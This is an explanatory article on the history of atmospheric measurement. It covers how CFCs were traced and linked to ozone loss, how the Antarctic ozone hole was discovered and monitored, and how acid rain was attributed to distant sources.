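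Ettre and Morris checked the more than 500 references in *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, and found that it relied on studies from the 1950s that had used other techniques. Measurements with the detector later confirmed Carson's conclusions, but writers often credit the detector with making the book possible, as the Marine Biological Association (2023) does.

### Haze in England and Ireland

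In the late 1960s Lovelock was working independently in a Wiltshire village, where the air sometimes turned hazy in summer when the wind blew from continental Europe. He thought the haze smelled like Los Angeles smog, but friends in the weather service thought it came from farming. In *Measuring the atmosphere*, an interview recorded in 2001, Lovelock recalled that he wanted to test the air for something that could come only from cities and industry.

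CFCs were suitable because they had no known natural source. In *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements*, Lovelock (1971) argued that neither chemical reactions at the Earth's surface nor living things were likely to put much gaseous fluorine into the air. Because the natural level of CFC-11 was zero, he also had a baseline without needing old ice or museum specimens.

Hazy air contained about three times as much CFC-11 as clear air, both in Wiltshire and on the west coast of Ireland. But even clear air from the Atlantic contained about 50 parts per trillion. (Ettre and Morris date the Irish readings to 1967, while other accounts put the discovery in 1970.) The gas might have drifted over from America, or it might have been building up worldwide. If it had only drifted over, there should have been very little in the southern hemisphere, far from most of the factories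 and users.

### The *Shackleton* voyage

Lovelock applied for a grant to measure CFCs on a voyage to Antarctica. By his account, the reviewers angrily rejected the application. One objected that Lovelock was claiming to measure parts per trillion of gases so inert that even parts per million would be hard to measure. The research council's staff could not overrule the reviewers, but they sent someone to check that his apparatus worked, then offered him a place on the research ship *Shackleton* and his fare home from Montevideo. He built the equipment for a few hundred pounds.

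The ship left England in November 1971, and Lovelock found CFC-11 in every air sample he tested along the route. Levels were roughly 50 parts per trillion, and higher in the north than in the south. His original figures are in the Science Museum Group's *James Lovelock's notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage*. He and two colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 1973.

### As much in the air as anyone had made

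One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so 50 to 60 ppt implies 1.2 to 1.5 million tonnes. That is four or five years' production at the 1972 rate of about 0.3 million tonnes a year. Because production had grown so quickly, it was also roughly comparable to all the CFC-11 made until then.

Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved* recounts that in 1971 Lovelock compared figures with Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont, the largest producer. Lovelock had estimated how much CFC gas was in the air, and McCarthy estimated how much had escaped since production began. To their surprise, the two figures were about the same, which implied that little or nothing was removing the gas.

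How much this match proves depends on how fast releases were growing. Suppose that E tonnes escape this year, that yearly releases have been growing at a steady rate g, and that the average molecule lasts L years. The total ever released is then E / g, and the amount still in the air is E / (g + 1/L). Dividing the second by the first gives

share still in the air = gL / (1 + gL)

If g is 0.15, or 15% a year, about 13% of the gas would remain if molecules lasted one year on average, 60% if ten years, and 88% if fifty. So the match ruled out quick removal. But most of the gas was only a few years old, and the estimates were too rough to show whether CFC-11 would last fifty years or indefinitely.

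Lovelock's 1973 paper stated that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard", a judgement he later accepted was wrong. The judgement was reasonable if the only question was whether breathing 50 ppt of an inert gas could poison anyone. He valued CFCs mainly as a way to trace air movement.

### The mechanism that Molina and Rowland proposed

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements in early 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. Mario Molina joined his group in 1973 and chose to work on the question.

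Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains how they first looked for anything that could remove CFC-11 from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up some gases, rain washes out others, and reactive molecules in the air oxidise most compounds that contain hydrogen. CFC-11 does not absorb visible light, barely dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen, so it escapes all three. It drifts about until it rises to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There it meets short-wavelength ultraviolet light that ozone and oxygen keep from reaching the air below, and the light breaks off a chlorine atom:

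CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then reacts with a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The oxygen atom could otherwise have formed new ozone. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already found this cycle in 1973 while studying chlorine from volcanoes and rocket exhaust, but CFCs were a far larger source.

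Sometimes chlorine reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. Other reactions can free the chlorine again, so the cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Rowland and Molina calculated that one chlorine atom would destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before then. At that rate, the chlorine in one tonne of CFC-11 could destroy about 100,000 tonnes of ozone, though sunlight constantly makes more.

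They published the prediction in June 1974. They estimated that CFC-11 and the similar gas CFC-12 would last between 40 and 150 years, so both would keep accumulating long after production stopped growing. At a constant rate of release, the amount in the air rises until the yearly loss equals the yearly release. If 0.3 million tonnes are released each year and the gas has a lifetime of 50 years, the amount levels off at 15 million tonnes, about ten times what the air then held. The long lifetime also meant that damage would continue for decades after any ban, and might increase at first while the gas already released rose into the stratosphere.

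### Testing the prediction

Manufacturers objected that nobody had found chlorine from CFCs in the upper atmosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect stratospheric air and found that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height much as Rowland and Molina had calculated. This was good evidence that ultraviolet light was breaking up the gas there, but it did not show how much ozone had disappeared.

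Some undiscovered process might also have removed CFCs lower down. Researchers could test for all such processes at once by repeating Lovelock's comparison with better data. In the northern hemisphere, CFC-11 rose from about 70 ppt in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. By 1995 the amounts released and the amounts remaining implied a lifetime of about 50 years, in line with the original calculation, which had assumed no important losses in the lower atmosphere.

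The United States banned most CFC spray cans from 1978 because CFCs were predicted to damage the ozone layer. Researchers first reported a large loss of ozone in 1985, over Antarctica.

### The unexpected emissions after 2012

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop making CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking CFCs, but less each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

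Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found instead that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, from about 2.1 ppt a year in 2002–2012 to 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They estimated that emissions had risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

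Such a small change could have come from the instruments. The researchers used electron capture detectors at remote stations and in the laboratory, and a mass spectrometer to measure flasks of air. All three systems showed the slowdown. Repeated tests of stored air and reference gases suggested that the calibration had stayed consistent to within about 0.2 ppt from 2010 to 2017.

A change in the winds was harder to rule out. If winds carried less CFC-11 to the stratosphere, less would break up, and its level in the atmosphere would fall more slowly even without new emissions. Montzka and colleagues found that this could account for up to half of the estimated increase in emissions. It could not explain the whole increase, because the difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and in their models that difference grew only when emissions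 did.

They also considered faster leakage from old foam. If the production reports were accurate, the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double over about 15 years, which they thought unlikely. The most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Air samples from Mauna Loa suggested that eastern Asia was a source of the CFC-11. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also tended to have more of other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts, a correlation that had been weak before. Wind calculations also traced the polluted samples back to eastern Asia.

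Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed this down using stations much nearer the source. Their method resembles Lovelock's work on the haze. They looked for peaks in the gas and calculated where the air had come from, but they used a weather model to estimate emissions from the peaks. They attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The location of a large part of the increase may therefore still be unknown.

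Evidence on the ground supported the attribution. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had investigated China's foam industry in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*).

### Emissions since the discovery

China announced stricter enforcement and new inspections, according to CSIRO's *Global CFC emissions now declining again as expected under the Montreal Protocol*. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level before the unexpected rise (NOAA, 2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, compared with about 7,200 before 2013. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement stopped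 most of the illegal production, but foam made during those years still contains CFC-11 that will slowly leak out.

*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Chinese emissions of CFC-12 have fallen too. One remaining problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projected that 3.6% would escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changed, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

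## The Antarctic ozone hole

Molina and Rowland explained in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone, but their chemistry gave no reason to single out Antarctica. Scientists expected the ozone layer to thin slightly worldwide, by too little to detect for years. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that spring ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. They had measured it with a type of instrument that the physicist Gordon Dobson first built in the 1920s.

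### How the Dobson spectrophotometer works

Ozone absorbs some wavelengths of ultraviolet light much more strongly than others that are only slightly longer. A Dobson spectrophotometer splits sunlight with prisms and compares its brightness at two such wavelengths, for example about 305 and 325 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The more ozone there is, the dimmer the shorter wavelength is relative to the longer one. Thin cloud hardly changes this ratio because it dims both wavelengths by about the same amount.

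Leaving aside the light that air and haze scatter, the amount of ozone is

X = (log R₀ − log R) / (k × m)

Here R is the brightness of the shorter wavelength divided by that of the longer one at the ground, and R₀ is the same ratio above the atmosphere. k is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, about 0.0018 per Dobson unit for this pair. m is the length of the light's path through the ozone layer divided by the length of a vertical path. It is 1 when the Sun is overhead and about 2 when the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon.

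One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure, so a typical column of 300 units would make a layer 3 mm thick. With m = 2, a 300-unit column reduces the ratio to about a twelfth of R₀, and a 200-unit column reduces it to about a fifth. Losing a third of the ozone therefore more than doubles the ratio.

Observers usually measure two pairs of wavelengths and subtract one result from the other, which removes most of the effect of haze. The subtraction also cancels many instrument faults, because a fault tends to shift all the wavelengths together, as Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey explained in an interview (Norton's *Jon Shanklin*, 1999).

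Observers on the ground can't measure R₀ directly, but they can calculate it from readings taken as the Sun moves across the sky. If the ozone stays constant, plotting log R against m gives a straight line, and extending the line to m = 0 gives log R₀. The survey calibrated its instruments in Antarctica this way. Sending an instrument away for comparison with the world standard would have interrupted the record for about two years, and the journey might have altered the instrument.

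### Normal springs at Halley Bay

The survey's station at Halley Bay, on a floating ice shelf, received its first Dobson instrument in 1956, in time for the International Geophysical Year. Dobson had expected the first readings to match those from Spitsbergen in the Arctic six months earlier, but in September and October they were about 150 units lower. He suspected a mistake by the observer or a fault in the instrument. In November the ozone suddenly rose to the expected level, and the same thing happened the next year.

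The low values were natural. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica from winter until well into spring and keeps out air richer in ozone. Anyone who used Spitsbergen as the baseline would have mistaken this difference between the two poles for a loss. According to the British Antarctic Survey, October ozone at Halley was normally about 300 units between 1956 and 1975, and it had dropped to 149 by 1996. Dobson's readings therefore don't prove, as some people have since claimed, that the ozone hole existed in 1956, before CFCs could have caused it.

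### Why scientists did not expect a hole

In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall that scientists expected to see the effect of CFCs first at a height of about 40 km, where ozone varies little naturally. There is not much ozone at that height, so models predicted the global total would fall by only about 1% per decade.

Suppose a station has one ozone figure a year, which varies naturally by about 5%. Under the detection formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, adapted to yearly readings, a fall of 1% per decade would take nearly 70 years to detect. October ozone at Halley fell much faster, by about 3% a year from 1976, and a fall at that rate would take about seven years to detect. Shanklin and his colleagues had thought that 50 or 100 years might pass before they saw anything significant in their data.

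Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that recent models simulated the air at 30° north, far from Antarctica, and that scientists often treated the results as global.

Even at Halley, nobody was looking for a trend in spring. Joseph Farman, who ran the ozone work, had helped show that Antarctic ozone varied least in late summer and autumn, so he expected a trend to appear first in those months. That would have been reasonable if CFCs reduced ozone equally all year, but the loss came almost entirely in spring, when ozone naturally varied most.

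### The backlog and the new instrument

Calculating the ozone amount from one reading took about ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule, and observers made up to a dozen readings a day, according to the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future*. The survey had published Halley's results up to 1972, but later readings had piled up on paper. Shanklin, a young physics graduate, joined in 1977 and began entering them into a computer.

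Shanklin had to correct many mistakes. Observers sometimes wrote down the time on the station's kitchen clock instead of universal time, or recorded a dial reading of 980 as 1020. He corrected a reading if one obvious slip, or occasionally two, could explain the error, and deleted the reading if it would have taken three.

For a public open day, Shanklin wanted to reassure visitors who had heard that spray cans and Concorde might damage the ozone layer. He compared a recent year with data from a decade or more earlier, expecting no difference, but the recent October values were clearly lower. Farman was not convinced by one low October, because the date when the vortex breaks up varies from year to year. The next October was low too, and as Shanklin worked through the backlog he found a steady decline.

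The survey was then looking for savings, and it considered ending the ozone measurements at Halley because nothing seemed to be changing.

An ageing instrument could also have made ozone appear to decline. The British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data* lists the same spectrophotometer, number 31, at Halley from 1968 until January 1982. The Survey had bought another, number 123, mainly so that it could bring its instruments home in turn for maintenance. Shanklin took number 123 to Halley in the summer of 1981–82 and ran the two side by side for a fortnight.

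The hut had room for only one instrument, so number 123 stood outside on the snow at about −12°C. At first some of its wavelength settings were wrong, because the maker's temperature corrections did not work in such cold. After Shanklin worked out new corrections, the two instruments agreed. Number 123 continued to record low ozone values in the following springs.

This overlap was in summer, so it could not rule out a fault that appeared only in spring. But the instrument normally stood in a heated hut, and monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal change. The decline continued even though the observers changed every two years. A fault would also have had to lower the readings in October while leaving those in February and March almost unchanged.

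In November 1984 Shanklin wrote up the decline for Farman and Brian Gardiner, the third member of the team. Farman wanted to publish an explanation along with the measurements, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985.

### What the 1985 paper showed

The paper compared ozone through the season in 1980–84 with the years up to 1973. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about a third thinner than in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Many accounts instead give a fall of 40%, which matches later satellite data on the drop in the lowest October averages over Antarctica between 1979 and 1985.

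Farman and his co-authors also plotted the October averages alongside the rising levels of CFC-11 and CFC-12. They drew the CFC scale upside down so that both curves fell together, as the caption reproduced in *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* shows. Shanklin later acknowledged that they had adjusted the scales to make the curves match. Adjusting the scales can make almost any two steady trends overlap, so the graph was a reason to suspect CFCs but weak evidence that they were the cause.

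A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported low ozone over the Syowa station in 1982, but his results attracted little notice when he presented them at a conference in 1984. Syowa's record had gaps, and the station was less often under the centre of the hole, so its data could not show a long decline as clearly as Halley's.

### Did NASA's software throw the low values away?

NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since late 1978. According to a popular story, the software rejected the low Antarctic values as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it rechecked the data after reading the British paper. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits that he told this story many times before checking it.

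The software did set the low values aside. The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back to space, and the amount scattered depends partly on the height of the ozone. The software therefore calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles' totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

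Schmidt puts the flag's threshold at 180 units. This is compatible with Bhartia and McPeters's figure of 200 for the lowest profile, because readings slightly below 200 could still pass. Flagging a reading did not delete it.

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the NASA data, say the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the measurements for October 1983. Processing was running about nine months late, so this happened in June 1984, though Schmidt says August. The team ruled out a fault in the satellite, then looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station had reported about 300 Dobson units for October, roughly twice the satellite's value. The station's operators had read the wrong channels on their Dobson instrument, and they later withdrew the data.

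Halley's correct readings could have settled the matter, but the survey had not sent them to the world ozone archive. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed values of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the team in Maryland.

In October 1984 new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference in Prague the following August. To process the low values, the team had made new ozone profiles by extending the trend between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. If a layer of air held 30 units in the 250-unit profile and 25 in the 200-unit profile, the team would assume 20 in a 150-unit profile. Later balloon flights showed that the real profiles had a different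 shape, but the error in total ozone was not large.

Farman gave a harsher account in an oral history that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article. He recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody at NASA was looking. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team, but the summary from December 1984 is strong evidence for their version because it predates the British paper by five months.

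Neither the flag nor the South Pole error explains why NASA missed the earlier decline. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, give these satellite values for October between 70° and 80° south:

| Year | Lowest value (Dobson units) | Average (Dobson units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 240 | 306 |
| 1971 | 249 | 334 |
| 1972 | 237 | 337 |
| 1979 | 235 | 333 |
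| 1980 | 212 | 270 |
| 1981 | 206 | 266 |
| 1982 | 186 | 283 |
| 1983 | 166 | 245 |
| 1984 | 162 | 240 |

The lowest value fell every year from 1979 to 1982 without going below 180. If these later figures are close to what the team had at the time, someone who plotted them could have seen a decline before the software began flagging large amounts of data. But the instruments deteriorated within a year of launch, and an expert panel had judged them unsuitable for detecting the small changes that models predicted. NASA didn't improve the total ozone record until about 1983. It would also have been hard to tell a trend from natural variability with only four Octobers of data.

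The satellites could show the extent of the loss, which Halley could not. At Prague in August 1985, Bhartia and his colleagues presented a map of low ozone across the whole continent, and the *New York Times* published a similar image that November. UKRI credits the discovery with leading directly to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Bhartia and McPeters, however, think plans to phase out CFCs were already under way and the hole mainly helped people accept them.

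### The flights of 1987

The measurements had established the loss but not its cause. Hartmann and colleagues describe three competing explanations. Chlorine and bromine from industrial gases might be destroying the ozone. The air over Antarctica might have begun to rise in spring instead of sinking, bringing up air with little ozone from below. Or solar activity might have produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone.

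In August and September 1987, researchers flew aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the vortex to test these explanations. Air rising from below should have carried up more of the long-lived gases that come from the Earth's surface, but their levels stayed fairly constant during September while ozone fell sharply. The solar explanation required more nitrogen oxides, but the researchers measured 500 to 4,000 ppt of reactive nitrogen compounds in the affected air, compared with 8,000 to 12,000 ppt outside it.

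Over Antarctica, chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, was 100 to 500 times as abundant as at similar heights in middle latitudes. It reached about 1,000 parts per trillion at 18 to 20 km. In August, air with more chlorine monoxide also tended to have more ozone, but by mid-September the pattern had reversed.

This reversal is better evidence than the September pattern alone. If some feature of the vortex had kept the two gases apart, they should have been apart in August as well. Chlorine needs sunlight to destroy ozone, and in August the Sun was only just returning. There was also enough chlorine monoxide to explain how fast the ozone was lost, provided scientists had understood the reactions correctly.

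The reactions depend on clouds that form in the polar stratosphere below about −78°C. Susan Solomon and others proposed in 1986 that chlorine compounds that are normally harmless to ozone react on the surfaces of cloud particles and release active chlorine. This mechanism also explains why the hole appeared between about 12 and 24 km, where the clouds form, and not at 40 km. The Arctic vortex is nearly 10°C warmer on average than the Antarctic vortex and breaks up more easily, so ozone loss there is usually smaller.

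The hole therefore depended on weather, though weather alone could not explain the ozone loss. The vortex kept the air cold and prevented ozone from flowing in. The loss in turn probably contributed to the lower spring temperatures that some scientists had taken as a sign of changed winds, because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight.

### Signs of recovery

The hole continued to deepen for years. *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995) found that both the average and the lowest October ozone values were still falling, and that the loss now lasted into January and February. The largest hole on record occurred in September 2000, when ozone-depleting chemicals were near their peak.

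Scientists measure the hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. From 7 September to 13 October 2025 it averaged 18.71 million square kilometres, the fifth-smallest since 1992 (NASA, 2025). In the same weeks of 2026 it averaged about 25 million, a third more and the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026).

Chlorine levels in the air could not have changed nearly enough in one year to cause this jump. NOAA attributes it to an unusually large and strong polar vortex, which created a wider area of very cold air. For the same reason, a small hole in a single year is poor evidence of recovery.

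A better sign is that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, as one would expect with less chlorine to destroy the ozone. The 2026 hole was also shallower than record holes of 10 or 20 years earlier, though ozone above the South Pole still fell to 105 units on 17 October. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. This is a calculation, not a direct measurement, but it separates the effect of the chemicals from that year's weather. NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

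### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The satellite record already combines data from several satellites. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* lists data from Nimbus-7 for 1979 to 1992, a Soviet satellite for 1993 and 1994, and two more American satellites for 1996 to 2016, with nothing for 1995. NASA has used newer instruments since 2016. No single satellite is likely to last until the ozone layer recovers, so each one needs a successor.

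Ground stations help researchers join satellite ozone records. By 1987 the ozone mapping instrument on Nimbus-7 had been drifting by about 0.4% a year relative to the network of ground-based Dobson instruments. That is 4% per decade, four times the global decline that models had predicted. The drift was small compared with the Antarctic loss, but ozone is recovering more slowly than it was lost, so an uncorrected drift of that size could hide or exaggerate the recovery.

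NOAA still measures ozone at the South Pole with a Dobson instrument and balloons. Ukraine took over Britain's Faraday station in 1996, renamed it Vernadsky, and continues its ozone record. Those measurements helped confirm that the 2025 hole closed on 1 December (National Antarctic Scientific Center of Ukraine's *Scientists record the shortest ozone hole since 2019*).

Halley's ozone record has become more fragile. In 2021 its automated Dobson instrument began the season's measurements on 27 August, while the station was empty. The power supply failed that night, and readings did not resume until 24 November, after staff had returned. As a result, the station where scientists discovered the ozone hole has almost no measurements of the 2021 hole.

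## Acid rain and its distant sources

CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, so their effect on the ozone layer depends little on which country releases them. Sulphur dioxide, one of the gases in the London smog, usually stays in the air for only a few days. In that time the wind can carry it more than a thousand kilometres, and some of it turns into sulphuric acid and comes down in rain. By the 1960s fish were dying out in lakes in southern Norway and Sweden, far from Europe's main coal-burning regions. Researchers had to show that acid rain was responsible, then work out whose chimneys the acid had come from.

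### The pH scale

Acidity depends on how many hydrogen ions water contains. Chemists express it as pH:

pH = −log₁₀ [H⁺]

[H⁺] is the number of moles of hydrogen ions in a litre, and a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles. A litre of rain contains 10 micromoles (millionths of a mole) of hydrogen ions at pH 5 and 100 at pH 4. A fall of one pH unit therefore means ten times the acidity, and a fall of 0.3 means about twice.

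Because the pH scale is logarithmic, averaging pH values understates the acidity of mixed rain. If a bucket collects equal amounts of rain at pH 4 and pH 5, the mixture contains 55 micromoles of hydrogen ions per litre, which is a pH of 4.26 rather than the 4.5 obtained by averaging the two values.

Pure water has a pH of 7, but clean rain is slightly acidic because carbon dioxide dissolves in it. Gorham (1976) gave its pH as about 5.7. Other natural acids can lower it further, and Driscoll and Fakharaei use about 5.2 as the background level at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire. Rain at pH 4.2 is 32 times as acidic as clean rain if the background is 5.7, but 10 times as acidic if it is 5.2.

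Alkaline dust and ammonia can neutralise the acid in rain. At many places in Asia, rain contains a lot of sulphate, the form sulphur takes in rainwater, without having a low pH. Researchers therefore measure sulphate as well as acidity.

### Odén's maps

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described the chemistry of rain around Manchester in 1852 and later coined the term "acid rain". Between 1955 and 1963, Eville Gorham worked out much of what acid rain does to lakes. Hardly anyone took notice of either man's work, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019).

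The data that revealed acid rain's distant sources came from a network set up to measure how much rain fertilised crops. The Swedish scientist Hans Egnér began collecting rain for it in 1947, and the network spread across Europe in the 1950s. Svante Odén, a soil scientist in Uppsala, added a Scandinavian network for lakes and rivers in 1961.

Odén (1968), in *Nederbördens och luftens försurning*, mapped the acidity of Europe's rain. In 1958 the yearly average was below pH 5 only in a limited area over the Netherlands. By 1965 that area had spread over central Europe, and the line marking pH 4.5 had reached southern Sweden. In 1967 rain in central Sweden had a pH of about 4.3. Odén traced wind paths and found that the winds had carried some of the pollution there from elsewhere.

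He then compared the rain with the lakes. A 1965 survey of almost a thousand Scandinavian lakes and rivers found water acid enough to affect fish over considerable areas. Another survey, of 600 lakes in western Scandinavia, found that pH had fallen by an average of 0.4 since 1959, so acidity had risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level in eight years.

Odén announced his conclusions in a newspaper in October 1967, before his full report appeared, and called the pollution "chemical warfare" among Europe's nations. The response in Sweden was partly hostile. *A chronology of global air quality* explains that scientists still understood little of the chemistry involved. Abroad, most members of a committee at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish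 delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had already crossed between continents.

Odén had good evidence that the rain was becoming more acidic and that some of the acid came from abroad. He could not say how much came from each country, and his surveys had not ruled out other causes of acidity in lakes.

### The record at Hubbard Brook

Gene Likens and his colleagues collected their first rain samples at Hubbard Brook in 1963. The samples had an average pH of about 4.1, according to the Cary Institute's *Acid Rain*. Likens, Herbert Bormann and Noye Johnson published the finding in 1972, showing that North America had acid rain too.

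In the first ten years of measurements, according to Appalachian State University's *Communities and Ecosystems*, the yearly average pH stayed between 4.03 and 4.21, while individual readings ranged from 2.85 to 5.95. Sulphuric acid supplied about 65% of the acidity and nitric acid about 30%. The forest is more than 100 km from the nearest major industry, so the pollution that formed these acids must have travelled a long way.

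The record had no baseline because the rain was already acid when measurements began. It also showed no overall trend over those ten years, as acidity rose slightly until 1971 and then fell back. Sceptics correctly pointed out that the longest American record did not show rain becoming more acid, but a steady level can still be far from natural, as Patterson had argued about lead.

### Whose sulphur fell where

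At a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972, Sweden presented its evidence, including a first estimate of how much of the sulphur falling on the country came from abroad. Eleven countries then took part in an OECD study from 1972 to 1977.

The researchers compiled inventories of emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used computer models to link the emissions to the measurements. Each model follows a parcel of air as the wind carries it. The parcel picks up sulphur dioxide from the chimneys it passes over. Some of the gas turns into sulphate on the way, and some of the sulphur drops out, especially when it rains. The model tracks each country's sulphur separately, so it can calculate how much falls in every other country.

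The result is a source-receptor table, which people also called a "blame matrix". Here is an invented one for two countries, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year:

| | Falls on A | Falls on B | Falls elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted by A | 40 | 15 | 45 | 100 |
| Emitted by B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 23 | 55 | 120 |

Each row shows where a country's sulphur goes, and each column shows where a country's deposits come from. Country B receives 23,000 tonnes, of which 15,000, or 65%, come from A. B's deposits would fall by 35% if it stopped emitting altogether, and by 33% if A halved its emissions. A has little reason to do this unless it wants to reduce its own deposits, 95% of which come from its own emissions.

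Rain collectors can check only part of this table. They measure how much sulphur falls on B in rain, but they can't show which country it came from, because sulphate from A is chemically the same as sulphate from B. If the collectors and other measurements in B gave a total of 27,000 tonnes, the model's total would be 4,000 tonnes too low, perhaps because one country had under-reported its emissions or because the model removed sulphur from the air too slowly. Comparing days with different winds can help show which explanation is right. The split between countries always depends on the model and on the emissions that governments report.

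The OECD study concluded in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) began the same year and became part of a 1979 treaty on air pollution that both sides in the Cold War signed. EMEP had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. EMEP (2013) describes reports for each country that give the calculated links between where pollution is emitted and where it ends up, and compare the model's results with local measurements.

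EMEP also checks that its national laboratories' readings are comparable. The programme's 43rd comparison of methods checked the values laboratories reported for test samples against the expected values. NILU's *EMEP* (2025) gives one laboratory's results.

### Land use, natural acidity and fossil diatoms

A lake can become acid without acid rain. In the 1970s, the Norwegian geologist Ivan Rosenqvist blamed changes in land use for acid lakes. He argued that as farmers gave up grazing in the hills, heather and trees grew back and made the soil more acid. In 1983, the American soil scientists Edward Krug and Charles Frink also argued that people who blamed acid rain had underestimated the soil's own acidity. Some lakes had been slowly losing alkaline minerals since the last ice age.

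To choose between these explanations, researchers needed to know when the lakes had become acid. Few pH records went back far enough, but lake mud preserves the remains of diatoms, single-celled algae with silica shells. In *Diatoms as indicators of surface-water acidity*, Battarbee, Charles and colleagues (2012) credit diatoms with a "pivotal role" in the debate.

Diatom species differ in the acidity they prefer. Researchers collect fresh mud from many lakes of known pH and work out the pH at which each species is most common. To estimate a lake's pH in the past, they count the shells of each species in an older layer of mud and average the species' preferred values, weighting each by its share of the shells. If 80% of the shells belong to a species that prefers pH 6 and 20% to one that prefers pH 5, the estimate is 5.8. Real estimates use many species and include a correction, because averaging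 pulls extreme values towards the middle.

Researchers date the layers by measuring lead-210, a radioactive form of lead that falls from the air. Half of it decays about every 22 years. If the supply has been steady, a layer with an eighth as much lead-210 as the surface layer is about 67 years old.

Battarbee and others tested the explanations in Galloway, in south-west Scotland. Natural acidification since the ice age should have caused little change after 1800, but diatoms from the Round Loch of Glenhead indicated that its pH was about 5.5 until the mid-nineteenth century and had fallen to about 4.7 by the late twentieth, a sixfold rise in acidity. Conifers were planted too late to have started this, and lochs without plantations also became acidic. Neither old documents nor pollen in the mud supported the idea that changes in vegetation or farming had caused it.

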